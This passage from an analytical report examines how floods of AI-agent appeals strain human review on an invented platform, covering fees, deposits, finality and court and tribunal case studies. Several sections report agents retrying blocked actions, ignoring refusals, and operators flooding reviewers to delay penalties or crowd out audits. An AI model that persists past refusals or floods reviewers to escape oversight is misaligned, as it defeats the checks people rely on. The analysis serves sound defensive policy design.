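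However, sampling mainly protects appellants as a group. If an appellant's case falls outside the sample, nobody with the power to change the result has considered it. AI may well let the capacity to *decide* appeals compound, but the capacity for human review still depends on how quickly a person can understand a case. Naito collected no data on assisted reviewers, so the argument doesn't establish how much time good assistance would save.

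### How less time changes decisions

Some of the best evidence on hurried review comes from patent examination. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied examiners at the US patent office, who get fewer hours per application as they rise through the pay grades. For applications about artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. The office assigns applications largely at random within each technical group, so senior examiners do not simply receive the easier ones.

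Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. In their 2014 working paper, an examiner's grant rate was 17.9 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, or nearly 8 points higher after allowing for years of experience. In a later draft, they estimated the effect at as much as 10 to 19 points after allowing for experience.

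Other results suggest that these extra grants were often mistakes. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. The inventors who received the resulting patents were also less likely to win protection in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application.

Promotions give examiners less time per application, but they also bring higher pay and eventually less supervision. Grant rates still rose after early promotions that left supervision unchanged, and they tended to fall as examiners spent longer in the same grade. Less time therefore seems the most likely cause of the jumps in grant rates, while experience may offset some of the damage.

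Hurried reviewers may make the opposite error with appeals. A US examiner has to grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it, so hurried examiners grant too many. On a platform where a penalty stands unless the reviewer finds a reason to lift it, the same pressure should make reviewers reject too many valid appeals.

The patent data can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a flood. Promotion roughly halves an allowance of many hours, whereas the flood cuts an allowance of ten minutes by 93 per cent, so the harm to decisions could be much greater.

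### When founded appeals become rare

A flood could also make review worse without reducing the time for each appeal. Suppose that 20 of the platform's usual 100 appeals are well-founded and a flood adds 1,900 unfounded ones. The well-founded share falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, even if the platform hires enough people to read every appeal. Not every surge has this effect. Shah and Levy found that dismissal rates barely moved as self-represented cases multiplied.

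Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of how people search for rare and common targets. In each, people looked for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image, that appeared in either about half the images or far fewer, usually 2 to 5 per cent. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not measurably change.

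In some studies this raised the share of targets that people missed from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no clear advantage over novices. The true effect is probably smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favour striking results.

These experiments apply only in part to appeals. A weapon is either in the bag or not, but a reviewer has to judge whether a case meets a standard, which is closer to sorting things into categories. Caruso and colleagues note that sorting experiments without feedback can produce the opposite effect. When examples of a category become rare, people widen the category and accept weaker examples. Platform reviewers may seldom learn whether a ruling was right, so a flood of weak appeals could make them more generous to borderline cases. The experiments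 give good reason to expect rarity to shift reviewers' standards, but the direction is uncertain.

Research on vigilance is even less relevant, because it typically asks people to watch for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with screening, where an image stays in view until the expert moves on. Appeals stay in view in the same way. Lapses of attention may still matter, however. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials. If mind wandering also explains what reviewers miss in appeals, extra reading time will not be enough.

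Peer review of scientific papers is more like reading appeals. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and each reviewer found about three of the nine errors on average.

Haste probably doesn't fully explain this. Reviewers in a *BMJ* trial of training spent an average of nearly two hours on a manuscript, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals*. Appeals may be easier to review than papers, since an appellant normally points out the alleged mistake, but a reviewer with plenty of time may still miss errors.

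### What counts as meaningful review

We call human review meaningful if the reviewer has enough time, information and authority to reach a different decision. An hour is of little use to a reviewer who cannot see the agent's logs, and a reviewer who has the logs but needs a manager's permission to lift a penalty can only recommend lifting it. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without having real control over it.

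This definition does not require reviewers to change many decisions. If the platform's checks are good, careful reviewers will uphold most of what they see, but they are hard to tell apart from reviewers who uphold everything because they have stopped reading.

Reversals are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are easy to misread. Suppose that 20 per cent of appeals are justified. On a normal day with 100 appeals, careful reviewers who recognise 90 per cent of the justified ones reverse 18 decisions and miss two. In a flood of 2,000 appeals a day, hurried reviewers who recognise only 30 per cent reverse 120 and miss 280. The platform could report more than six times as many corrections as before while failing hundreds of appellants a day.

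The reversal *rate* is a better warning, since it falls from 18 to 6 per cent in this example. But it would also fall if the new appeals were weaker. To find out the cause, the platform could have a second reviewer thoroughly reread a random sample of rejected appeals without knowing the first result. It could also give randomly chosen appeals more reading time. If those appeals succeed more often, the usual reading time is probably too short.

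A very short reading time in the platform's own logs is good evidence of an inadequate review. Nobody can properly review a ten-page appeal in 43 seconds. A long reading time is much weaker evidence of a proper review, as the *BMJ* experiment suggests, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open while they do something else.

Seeded errors test reviewers more directly. The platform would mix in appeals whose correct outcome it already knows and record how often reviewers got them right. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system already used in airports, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take further training.

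Seeding may also improve performance. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10 per cent of displays. Adding trials that contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary trials without a noticeable rise in false alarms. But when students looked for two letters, the benefit depended on how often the added trials contained each one. A platform that seeded only appeals about misread rules might therefore make its reviewers better at spotting misread rules but hardly better at spotting other mistakes. It would also learn little about how well they handled those other mistakes.

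There is less reason to rely on seeding (inserting test cases) as a fix. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. But double reading would be hard to adopt on a platform whose reviewers are already exhausted, because it doubles their load.

Measuring reviewers' accuracy with seeded appeals takes fairly little reviewer time. Five seeded appeals a day would take 50 of the platform's 1,440 daily reviewer minutes and produce 100 results in 20 working days. If reviewers decided 80 of them correctly, their true success rate on such cases would probably be between 72 and 88 per cent.

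Naito suggests plotting error rates against daily workload, setting the limit safely below the point where errors begin to rise, and checking it periodically with seeded errors. The platform could use the same method to test its assumption that ten minutes per appeal is enough. If errors were already common at that pace, the team's real capacity would be lower than 144 appeals a day, and exhaustion would begin sooner than one would expect from the queue.

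## What an appellant can gain from volume

Overloading a review body helps an appellant only if some rule then gives the appellant something it wants, such as extra time or an automatic approval. If all 2,000 agents on the invented platform appeal against a penalty on the same day, and every penalty stays in force until a reviewer lifts it, the agents gain nothing and wait longer for a decision.

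Five kinds of rule can let an appellant gain from filing many appeals. A platform can change any of them, but each change makes things harder for appellants with good cases.

| What volume can win | Rule that makes it possible | Rule that closes the route | Cost to honest appellants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | An appeal suspends the decision | Repeat appeals suspend nothing | The penalty may do its damage before anyone reads the appeal |
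| Lapse | Silence after a deadline counts as consent | Silence settles nothing | They cannot tell when they are in the clear |
| Repetition | A losing appellant may file again | A decided matter stays decided | A mistaken rejection becomes permanent |
| Diversion | Appeals and other work share the same reviewers | Other work has its own reserved hours | Appeals wait longer |
| Attrition | The other side must answer every filing | The other side answers only if a reviewer asks | The reviewer first sees the case without the other side's records |

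### Delay

If an appeal suspends a penalty, a longer queue makes the appeal more valuable. An agent with a hopeless case would gain less than an hour on the platform on a quiet day, but could gain about 13 working days during the flood. Delay attacks on software-run dispute systems exploit the same rule.

American bankruptcy courts have long faced this problem. A bankruptcy petition automatically stops creditors from collecting debts or seizing property. In the federal appeals court ruling *In re Smith*, Judge Lynch (2018) quotes a 1997 commission's description of debtors who filed on the eve of a foreclosure or eviction only to delay it. They dropped the case when the threat passed and filed again when the creditor next took action.

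In 2005 Congress weakened the protection for repeat filers. If a debtor files again within a year of a dismissal, the protection ends after 30 days unless the debtor or a creditor persuades the court that the new filing is in good faith. After two dismissals in a year, a new petition brings no automatic protection.

Leland Smith's case shows the harm this can do. Courts had dismissed his two earlier bankruptcy cases because he missed payments, and nobody asked for an extension within 30 days of his third petition. The appeals court held that his protection from creditors had ended completely, and it did not have to find that he had abused the system. Yet the bankruptcy court eventually approved his plan to pay $800 a month for five years. If he had asked for an extension, the law would have presumed bad faith because of the missed payments, and he would have needed clear and convincing evidence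 to rebut that.

European asylum law protects first appeals more than later ones. Its new procedures regulation covers applications lodged from 12 June 2026, according to Zalar (2026). Applicants can normally stay in the country until a court decides their first appeal, but they have no automatic right to stay for a second. Someone who files another application at the last minute merely to delay removal can lose the right to stay while the authorities consider it, but only if the application clearly contains nothing new and removal carries no risk of refoulement (returning someone to a place where they face persecution or similar harm).

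### Missed deadlines

Other deadlines are meant to protect people from slow reviewers by letting a matter go ahead if nobody objects in time. Suppose the platform lifts any penalty that its reviewers have not upheld within two working days. The reviewers can decide 288 of the 2,000 appeals in that time, so the other 1,712 penalties lapse without review. The agents do not need to coordinate, because each additional appeal makes reviewers less likely to reach any given weak one in time.

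US merger control has a deadline of this kind. Firms planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which generally have 30 days to investigate before deciding whether to ask for more information. The FTC's *Adjusting merger review to deal with the surge in merger filings* (2021) reported a "tidal wave" of notifications that strained its ability to meet the deadlines. Firms could still complete a merger if nobody had read the notification, although these notifications were not appeals and the FTC did not accuse firms of filing them to overwhelm it.

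The FTC responded by warning some firms that its investigation remained open and that they would merge at their own risk. It also stressed that its silence had never meant approval. Wilson (2021), an FTC commissioner, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* that this was unfair because firms accept an expensive review partly in return for "repose", the confidence that the government will leave a completed merger alone. She also doubted that volume explained the strain, since notifiable deals had averaged 273 a month over the previous year, compared with 359 in the late 1990s. She suspected that the FTC was considering stricter standards that would make more deals look problematic.

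It is unclear whether the warnings deterred anyone. The Day's *Pfizer, Thermo Fisher among 200 companies warned by FTC over acquisitions* reported that the FTC had sent 204 letters, equal to about 2.6 per cent of the notifications in the period, and had not tried to break up any of the mergers concerned. This may be because most were lawful. Wilson estimated that roughly 95 per cent of deals are harmless or beneficial, which would leave only about ten problem cases among 204 typical deals, although the FTC presumably warned the more doubtful ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Offers Antitrust Insights from the Administration's First Six Months* (2025) reported that a senior Justice Department official had said the department would not send such letters.

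Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, offers a different remedy for missed deadlines. If a judge doesn't decide an appeal within 90 days, the appellant can take it to the next level, the Medicare Appeals Council, and after another 90 days without a decision, to a federal court. This offered little relief, according to a primer by HHS, the US health department. At the end of the 2015 fiscal year, 884,017 appeals were waiting at the judges' level, although hospitals had already settled about a quarter of them. The Council had a backlog of 14,874 appeals and could decide about 2,300 a year. Moving cases up a level avoids granting weak appeals by default, but it helps honest appellants only if the higher body has time to hear them.

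### What happens while a matter waits

Suspensions and deadlines are both default rules, which determine what happens to a matter that nobody has reviewed. Suppose the platform receives a one-day flood of appeals against blocked actions. If every action stays blocked until a reviewer allows it, operators with valid appeals may lose weeks of legitimate work, and an unscrupulous operator could flood the system just to slow its competitors down. If an appeal instead lets the action go ahead, work continues, but the platform's checks stop only the agents that do not appeal.

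Neither default is right for every action. Let *f* be the share of blocked actions that are harmless, *c* the daily cost of holding up a harmless one, *T* the wait in days and *D* the damage that a harmful action would do. Holding everything costs *f* × *c* × *T* per case on average, while letting everything through costs (1 − *f*) × *D*. Holding is therefore better when

*D* > *f* × *c* × *T* / (1 − *f*)

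If a fifth of the blocked actions are harmless and each of those costs €50 per day of delay, holding an action through a one-day queue is worthwhile only if it could do more than €12.50 of damage. With a 13-day queue, the threshold rises to €162.50. A platform that kept recalculating would loosen its checks as the queue grew, so a flood of appeals would get some actions released even if reviewers would have rejected every appeal. It is safer to set the default for each kind of action in advance and keep to it during a surge.

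The formula treats *D* as fixed, but *D* depends heavily on whether the platform can undo the action. Removing a post for a fortnight may do little harm because the platform can restore it from a copy, but the platform cannot make people forget a password that an agent has published. Some actions can be reversed in theory but not in practice. Wilson recalls that before firms had to give advance notice of mergers, the government could sue to undo a completed one, but separating the combined businesses was like trying to "unscramble the eggs".

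Holding an action can also do permanent harm. If an auction closes while an agent's bid is awaiting review, a successful appeal won't restore the chance to bid. The asylum rules take this into account by keeping the protection where removal might lead to persecution, even for an applicant who is clearly stalling. In other cases, the platform can take a measure between holding and releasing. It could put a disputed payment in escrow, where neither side can spend it, or narrow an agent's permissions while reviewers are overloaded.

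### Repetition and finality

An appellant who can keep refiling does not need a good case, only one reviewer who makes a mistake. Suppose reviewers wrongly grant 2 per cent of unfounded appeals. Each filing fails with probability 0.98, so if the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 filings succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

An agent that stops as soon as it wins would file about 32 times on average and use more than five hours of reviewers' time. It can offset more accurate review by filing more appeals. If reviewers wrongly granted only 0.5 per cent of unfounded appeals, the agent would have a 22 per cent chance of winning at least once in 50 attempts, but 200 attempts would bring the chance back to 63 per cent.

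The 64 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is generous to the appellant. If every reviewer sees the same flaw in the case, the fiftieth attempt is as hopeless as the first. Hurried reviewers may also reject more appeals of every kind, as the previous section suggested, which would make repetition less effective during a flood. The true chance is probably well below 64 per cent, but it still rises with every attempt.

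*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem in academic publishing. In its basic model, authors know how good their papers are, reviewers judge them imperfectly, and authors can resubmit after a rejection. Authors then either never submit a paper or keep submitting it until the conference accepts it. If the conference sets its bar at the quality it wants, it will end up accepting weaker papers too, because some will eventually get generous reviewers after being resubmitted. It therefore has to set the bar above the quality it wants.

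Zhang and colleagues call the difference the resubmission gap, and it grows when reviewers are less accurate or authors are more patient. Agents that lose nothing by refiling are presumably very patient. But if the platform raised its bar to compensate, an appellant with a good case who filed once would face a standard designed for someone who files 50 times.

Finality, which lawyers call *res judicata*, is a more direct answer. A decided matter stays decided unless a new attempt brings something new. The European asylum rules apply this principle to repeat applications. After a preliminary examination, the authorities reject a repeat application as inadmissible unless it contains new elements that significantly improve the applicant's chances or address the reasons an earlier application was found inadmissible.

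Finality makes some mistaken rejections permanent, but on a normal day it sacrifices only a little accuracy to keep appeals within the platform's capacity. Reviewers miss two of the 20 founded appeals on such a day. A second hearing would probably catch both, but the platform doesn't know which two they are. If it offered everyone a second hearing, about 80 losing appellants might accept, bringing the total to 180 appeals a day, more than the 144 its reviewers can handle. Reviewers would also wrongly grant one or two more unfounded appeals.

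Making rulings final is a much worse trade-off during a flood. In the earlier example, hurried reviewers missed 280 of 400 well-founded appeals in a day, and finality would make all those mistakes permanent. A ruling should become final only if the reviewer had enough time to consider the case. The platform could mark rulings from days when reading times fell too low and let those appellants file once more after the surge.

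Finality also requires the platform to recognise old appeals that have been reworded, which a simple text comparison cannot do. Numbering decisions and allowing one appeal against each would not solve this, because an agent could repeat the blocked action and receive a new decision to appeal, even if nothing else had changed. The limit has to apply to the underlying dispute, and somebody has to judge whether the facts are the same.

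Even if a reviewer needed only two minutes to check each refiling for anything new, 2,000 refilings would take 67 hours. Attaching the earlier ruling to each new appeal would help the reviewer concentrate on what had changed. Zhang and colleagues found that limiting resubmissions of papers or reusing old reviews could reduce the reviewing load without lowering quality. However, the saving was sometimes small, and they tested these policies only in a simple model in which every paper is either good or bad.

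### Diversion and attrition

Sometimes an appellant benefits in a matter unrelated to its appeals. If the same four reviewers also carry out audits, appeals that fill all 24 of their working hours leave no time for auditing. An operator with something to hide then benefits even if all its appeals fail. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* raises the possibility of hostile actors flooding agencies to incapacitate them.

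The platform can prevent this by reserving hours for audits. Reserving six hours a day would reduce its capacity for appeals from 144 to 108. It could still handle the usual 100, but by the simple queueing formula the average time to a decision would rise from 8 minutes to 45. On a busy day with 130 appeals, all of which the full team could have finished, 22 would have to wait until the next morning.

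Medicare protects patients by giving their appeals priority. In the 2015 fiscal year, five of the more than 20,000 appellants at the judges' level filed over 40 per cent of the appeals. Priority kept about 5,000 patients from waiting behind those five appellants. Smaller healthcare providers had to wait because they had no priority.

Volume can also wear down the opposing party. If an operator's agents file 50 complaints against a small competitor that needs an hour to answer each one, the competitor faces 50 hours of work and may concede cases it would have won. The platform can remove this pressure by requiring an answer only after a reviewer finds that a complaint raises a real question. But a complainant whose proof is in the competitor's logs might fail at that stage, before anyone asks to see them.

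A public body can also give way under pressure. Medicare responded to its backlog by offering hospitals partial payment for certain claims if they withdrew their appeals. HHS counted 42,483 appeals closed this way in fiscal year 2015 and another 215,863 that had settled but not yet been closed, which together equalled more than three years of the judges' work. Some hospitals presumably received money for weak claims they would have lost, and others accepted less than they were owed on strong ones. The settlement was probably sensible, since the alternative was to wait for years, but it also gave future appellants reason to hope that a large enough backlog would lead to an offer.

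### Deliberate and accidental volume

There is reasonable evidence that people use volume deliberately. The bankruptcy commission described debtors who filed only to delay their creditors. HHS saw a marked increase after 2012 in companies specialising in Medicare appeals, and concluded that "some providers find repetitive appeals good business practice", partly because filing was free. It drew this conclusion largely because a few appellants filed so many of the appeals. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large supplier will have more claims refused than a small one. HHS also gives no success rates for the biggest filers, which in one quarter included a state agency.

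*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* points to companies that have long submitted standardised claims in bulk, such as those for delayed flights, in return for a share of the payout. These companies have an obvious reason to use agents. In all these examples, however, people chose the strategy, and there is no comparable evidence of agents choosing it by themselves.

Agents may still produce excess filings without such a plan. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to training that rewards a model for success that a program can verify. If the reward depends only on the final result, however many attempts it took, a model has little reason to stop after a refusal.

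Some experiments are consistent with this explanation, though none involved appeals to humans. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), agents faced questions that the available material could not answer. When the search tool returned a refusal, three of the agents declined to answer 84 per cent of the time on average, up from 24 per cent with an ordinary tool. Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded the answer "unknown", declined less than 1 per cent of the time. However, two of Anthropic's models also largely ignored the refusal, and giving an unsupported answer is different from asking again.

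*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured repeated requests directly, using software that blocks an agent's forbidden actions. One small model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 actions, an average of 1.9 per action. When the software explained its refusals, the average fell to 1.4. Across all the models, blocked attempts fell from 983 to 719, and agents more often met the missing requirement, for instance by getting a user's confirmation. A platform that gives reasons for its rejections might therefore receive fewer pointless appeals and more useful ones.

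A clearly final refusal also seems to reduce repeat requests. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested commercial AI search services and found that OpenAI's sent three to eight requests after a temporary server error but only one after a permanent refusal. When the server's response specified a ten-second wait, none of the services waited and then retried, and OpenAI's retried too early in one test. A platform that needs agents to wait should therefore probably enforce the pause itself.

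Retry loops like the one described earlier have a different cause, since the agent cannot tell whether its first request got through. The receiving system can discard the extra copies if the agent reuses an identifying key from the original request. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found that small changes in wording can affect whether an agent reuses the correct key. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the instructions called a spare key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models made no such mistakes.

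Not all agents persist. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked agents to check the disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling them to stay out. Claude Code agents stopped even when they were told in their instructions that the owner had authorised the check.

Whether the volume is deliberate or accidental affects which remedies will work. An operator that floods the platform to gain time will probably stop once appeals no longer suspend penalties. An agent with a faulty retry loop or a trained habit of retrying will keep filing, whether or not it gains anything, until its operator notices and fixes it. As long as appeals are free, the operator may have little reason to check for the problem.

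## Filing costs: fees, deposits and waiting

Filing requirements would give operators a reason to notice how many appeals their agents file. An appeal could require a fee, a deposit that the appellant loses if the appeal fails, computing time, or hours that a person has to spend waiting. All of these discourage some good appeals as well as some weak ones.

### When an appeal is worth filing

Suppose an appellant has a chance *p* of winning, would gain *B* from a win and has to spend *c* to file. An appellant who cares only about money files when

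*p* × *B* > *c*

Many individuals do not calculate like this, because confusion or stigma also affects their decisions. But *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* notes that models of this type often describe whole populations accurately.

If a win is worth €100 and filing costs €1, any appeal with more than a 1 per cent chance of success is worth filing. If an agent can write and file the appeal for one cent, the threshold falls to one chance in 10,000. Almost every penalised agent can find an argument that good, so a filing cost near zero deters almost no appeals. The effort of writing an appeal used to deter many of them. Someone who needed three hours to write one, and valued the time at €20 an hour, would have needed at least a 60 per cent chance of winning €100 to make it worthwhile.

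A deposit, *D*, restores some of this restraint. The appellant gains *B* with probability *p*, loses *D* with probability 1 − *p* and spends *c* either way, so filing pays when

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *c* > 0

Rearranging gives the lowest chance of success at which an appeal is worth filing:

*p* > (*c* + *D*) / (*B* + *D*)

With *B* at €100 and *c* at €1, the cut-off rises with the deposit as follows:

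| Deposit | Lowest chance worth filing |
|---|---|
| None | 1 per cent |
| €10 | 10 per cent |
| €25 | 21 per cent |
| €100 | about 50 per cent |
| €300 | 75 per cent |

A €25 fee that the platform kept whatever the result would have a similar effect, with a cut-off of 26 per cent, but it would cost people with good appeals much more. An appellant with a 90 per cent chance of winning would lose, on average, €2.50 of a €25 deposit, but all of a €25 fee.

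The deposit should be low enough to let in some appeals that will probably fail, because they can still be worth hearing. Shavell (2010) argues that an appeal is not worth considering if the expected benefit of a reversal is less than the cost of the review. Suppose ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs the platform €10 and correcting a mistake is worth €100. Appeals with less than a 10 per cent chance of success then cost more than they are worth, and a €10 deposit sets the cut-off at that point. Reviewing one hundred appeals with a 15 per cent chance each would cost €1,000 and produce corrections worth €1,500 on average, but a €25 deposit would keep them all out. For appeals with chances somewhat above the threshold, Shavell recommends discretionary review, in which the court first decides whether to take the appeal.

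### Whether one charge can separate good appeals from bad

The case for charging appellants rests on their knowledge of whether their appeals are well founded. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that using this knowledge saves resources, because the higher court hears only the cases that somebody appeals. The process works best if people with well-founded appeals file them and others do not.

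Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) states when a fee *f* achieves this:

return on a founded appeal > *c* + *f* > return on an unfounded appeal

If filing is so expensive that even founded appeals do not pay, a subsidy can bring them forward in the same way.

On the platform, careful reviewers grant about 90 per cent of founded appeals and 2 per cent of unfounded ones. With €100 at stake, a founded appeal is worth €90 on average and an unfounded one €2. If filing costs €1, both are worth filing, but adding a €10 fee leaves only the founded appeals worth filing. Any fee between €1 and €89 has the same effect. If hurried reviewers grant only 30 per cent of founded appeals, the upper limit falls to €29, and if they decide at random, no fee can deter unfounded appeals without also deterring founded ones. A platform should therefore introduce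 charges before its reviewers are exhausted.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that the state cannot charge more for unfounded appeals because it cannot tell which appeals are unfounded. This is true when an appeal is filed, but Shavell's fee is the same for everyone and deters unfounded appeals because their expected return is lower. A deposit also makes unfounded appeals more expensive on average, because appellants forfeit it only if they lose. At the platform's success rates, a €25 deposit costs an appellant an average of €2.50 if the appeal is founded and €24.50 if it is unfounded. The objection therefore has little force against deposits as long as rulings are reasonably accurate. When a founded appeal is wrongly rejected, the appellant loses the deposit as well as the case.

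Schwartz's other objection is harder to answer. If the fee worked perfectly, judges would know that every appeal was founded and could grant them all without reading them. People with unfounded appeals would then start filing again. Shavell proposed procedural rules to stop judges from treating the filing of an appeal as evidence that it was founded. Schwartz replied that rational judges would have no reason to obey such rules. Shavell reported in reply that teachers of civil procedure thought it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for an appeals judge to cite the fact of the appeal as a reason.

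That may stop judges from writing down the inference, but it does not stop a busy reviewer from skimming. The platform could check for skimming by mixing unfounded appeals in with the real ones. A modest deposit also reduces the problem, because many appeals with a 10 or 20 per cent chance of success still come in, so reviewers cannot safely assume that the appellant is right.

Both sides of this debate start by assuming that appellants know whether they have a good case, although Shavell's original article also considered appellants with imperfect information. Language models could make appellants' estimates worse. Wolters Kluwer (2026), citing Australia's Fair Work Commission, notes that people become more confident about filing when generative AI assesses their prospects. In the model, the appellant's estimate of *p* rises as *c* falls.

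Someone whose chatbot estimates a 60 per cent chance of success when the real chance is 5 per cent will readily put down a €25 deposit on a €100 claim, and will lose about €20 on average. An operator with 50 agents would see these losses accumulate and could adjust, but a person who appeals only once finds out too late to do so.

### Fees in British employment tribunals

The best evidence on how fees affect caseloads comes from Britain. Employment tribunals, which hear disputes over matters such as unpaid wages, dismissal and discrimination, were free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees, mainly to recover costs but also to discourage weak and vexatious claims. A single claimant had to pay £390 in total to take a simple claim to a hearing and £1,200 for a more complex one. The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and the UK Supreme Court struck them down in *R (on the application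 of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). The judgment describes the fees' effects in detail.

Claims fell by 66 to 70 per cent and stayed down. The government's review estimated that a better economy alone would have reduced single claims by only about 8 per cent. Officials had expected fees to have a much smaller effect, with a high estimate that each £100 of fee would reduce demand by 5 per cent. That implies a fall of about a fifth for a £390 fee.

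Claims succeeded consistently less often after the fees came in than before, so the claims that remained were not stronger, but they were larger. The share of successful race discrimination claims with awards below £3,000 fell from 34 to 8 per cent in three years, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760.

The deposit formula helps explain this. Tribunals normally ordered the employer to repay a winning claimant's fee, so the fee worked somewhat like a deposit. For a £500 claim with a £390 fee, ignoring other costs, the cut-off is 390 / (500 + 390), or 44 per cent. But a government study had found that only about half of successful claimants received their full award, even after trying to enforce it, and about a third received nothing. If a winner has an even chance of collecting both the award and the fee, the cut-off doubles to 88 per cent. With the same chance of collecting, the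 cut-off for a £10,000 claim with a £1,200 fee is 21 per cent.

A worker with an 80 per cent chance of winning £500 would therefore have stayed away, while one with a 25 per cent chance of winning £10,000 would have gone ahead. The fees deterred small claims more than weak ones, which probably explains part of the fall in the success rate. Settlements may have mattered too, because some employers reportedly put off negotiating to see whether the claimant would pay the fee, and this would have changed the mix of cases that reached a decision.

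The court accepted that a government may charge fees and use them to discourage frivolous claims. It held these fees unlawful because they effectively prevented some people from using the tribunals. One example before the court was a single mother who worked full-time as a secretary. On the government's own figures, she would have had to spend nothing on things like clothes and social life for two months to bring a simple claim. The court added that even an affordable fee can block access if it makes bringing a claim irrational, as a £390 fee does for most claims worth £500.

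Fee waivers did not solve the problem. The government had expected 77 per cent of claimants to get all or part of the fee waived, but the share was still only about 29 per cent in 2016. Claimants with £3,000 in savings could not get help with most fees, even if the money was a redundancy payment they had just received. Officials could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, and did so 31 times in a year with 86,130 individual claims.

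A charge that rises with the amount in dispute would be less biased against small claims. England's county courts already worked this way, with online fees that started at £50 for claims of up to £300. If the deposit is a fixed share *k* of the stakes, and *c* is small, the cut-off becomes

*kB* / (*B* + *kB*) = *k* / (1 + *k*)

A deposit of 25 per cent sets the cut-off at 20 per cent whether the penalty is €40 or €4,000, because *B* cancels out. The platform would still have to value non-monetary penalties, such as the loss of a permission. The tribunals had a similar difficulty with claims for rest breaks or a written statement of employment terms, which may bring no money.

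### Refunds and costs orders

Nancy Griswold, then the chief judge of the office that hears Medicare appeals, proposed a fee to deal with its backlog. According to AAPC's *Are Medicare Appeal Fees In Your Future?*, providers, suppliers and state agencies would have paid for each claim at each level of appeal, and those who won in full would have got their money back. Griswold wanted frequent filers to assess their appeals more carefully before submitting them. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, objected that the fee would discourage providers from helping patients with appeals and stop state agencies from seeking coverage for the poorest patients.

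It is fairer to wait for the final result of an appeal before deciding who loses the deposit. The Center put the denial rate at the lowest level of Medicare appeals at 98 per cent, so a refund that depended on winning at that level would be nearly worthless, even to appellants who went on to win higher up. A rule that returns money only after a complete win also penalises appellants who were right about most of a decision.

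A tribunal can order a party to pay costs at the end of a case instead of collecting money at the start. In *Khan v Aldi*, Aldi dismissed a supermarket employee three days before he had worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal. He lodged an AI-generated claim with the Fair Work Commission the same evening. HCAMag's *Worker must pay ALDI's costs after running dismissal claim on AI* (2026) reports that he carried on despite two clear warnings. He conceded only at the hearing that he did not qualify, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* (2026), and had to pay A$1,230 towards Aldi's legal costs.

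The order was unusual because each side normally pays its own costs at the Commission, and the Commission said it hoped to deter others. It penalised Khan for continuing without checking the AI's arguments against the Commission's guidance, not for using AI. Unlike a deposit, which treats every losing appellant alike, a costs order can make this distinction, and it requires nothing upfront from an honest claimant.

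The effect of charging losing claimants depends on how often they are charged. If one losing claimant in 50 had to pay A$1,230, the expected cost of losing would be about A$25, and many claimants would not know about the risk. The tribunal also has to make a second decision about a case it has already finished, and it may not be able to collect the money. Collection would be harder on a platform where operators can close their accounts.

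Some evidence suggests that the risk of paying costs does not deter people who trust a chatbot. In Australia's Federal Court, where losers often pay the winner's costs, applications by people without lawyers have risen steeply, according to an article carried by the Hindustan Times. Much of the increase comes from appeals by people who had already lost in a lower court or tribunal. We cannot tell how many more would have filed without the costs rule, because we have no similar court without one for comparison. But the rise is what we would expect if people either did not know the rule or were sure they would win.

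Bloomberg Law's *AI is Creating More Work for Australia's Workplace Tribunal* (2026) reports that the Fair Work Commission's workload has grown by an estimated 70 per cent over three years, and that the Commission says AI tools contributed. From 20 October 2026, the Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026) requires anyone who prepares documents with generative AI to say when and how they used it and to check that each document is correct and relevant. The extra work may make a person hesitate before filing. An agent could write the declaration as easily as the claim, so the requirement would limit agents' filings only if a named person were held responsible for false declarations.

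### Who pays when an agent files

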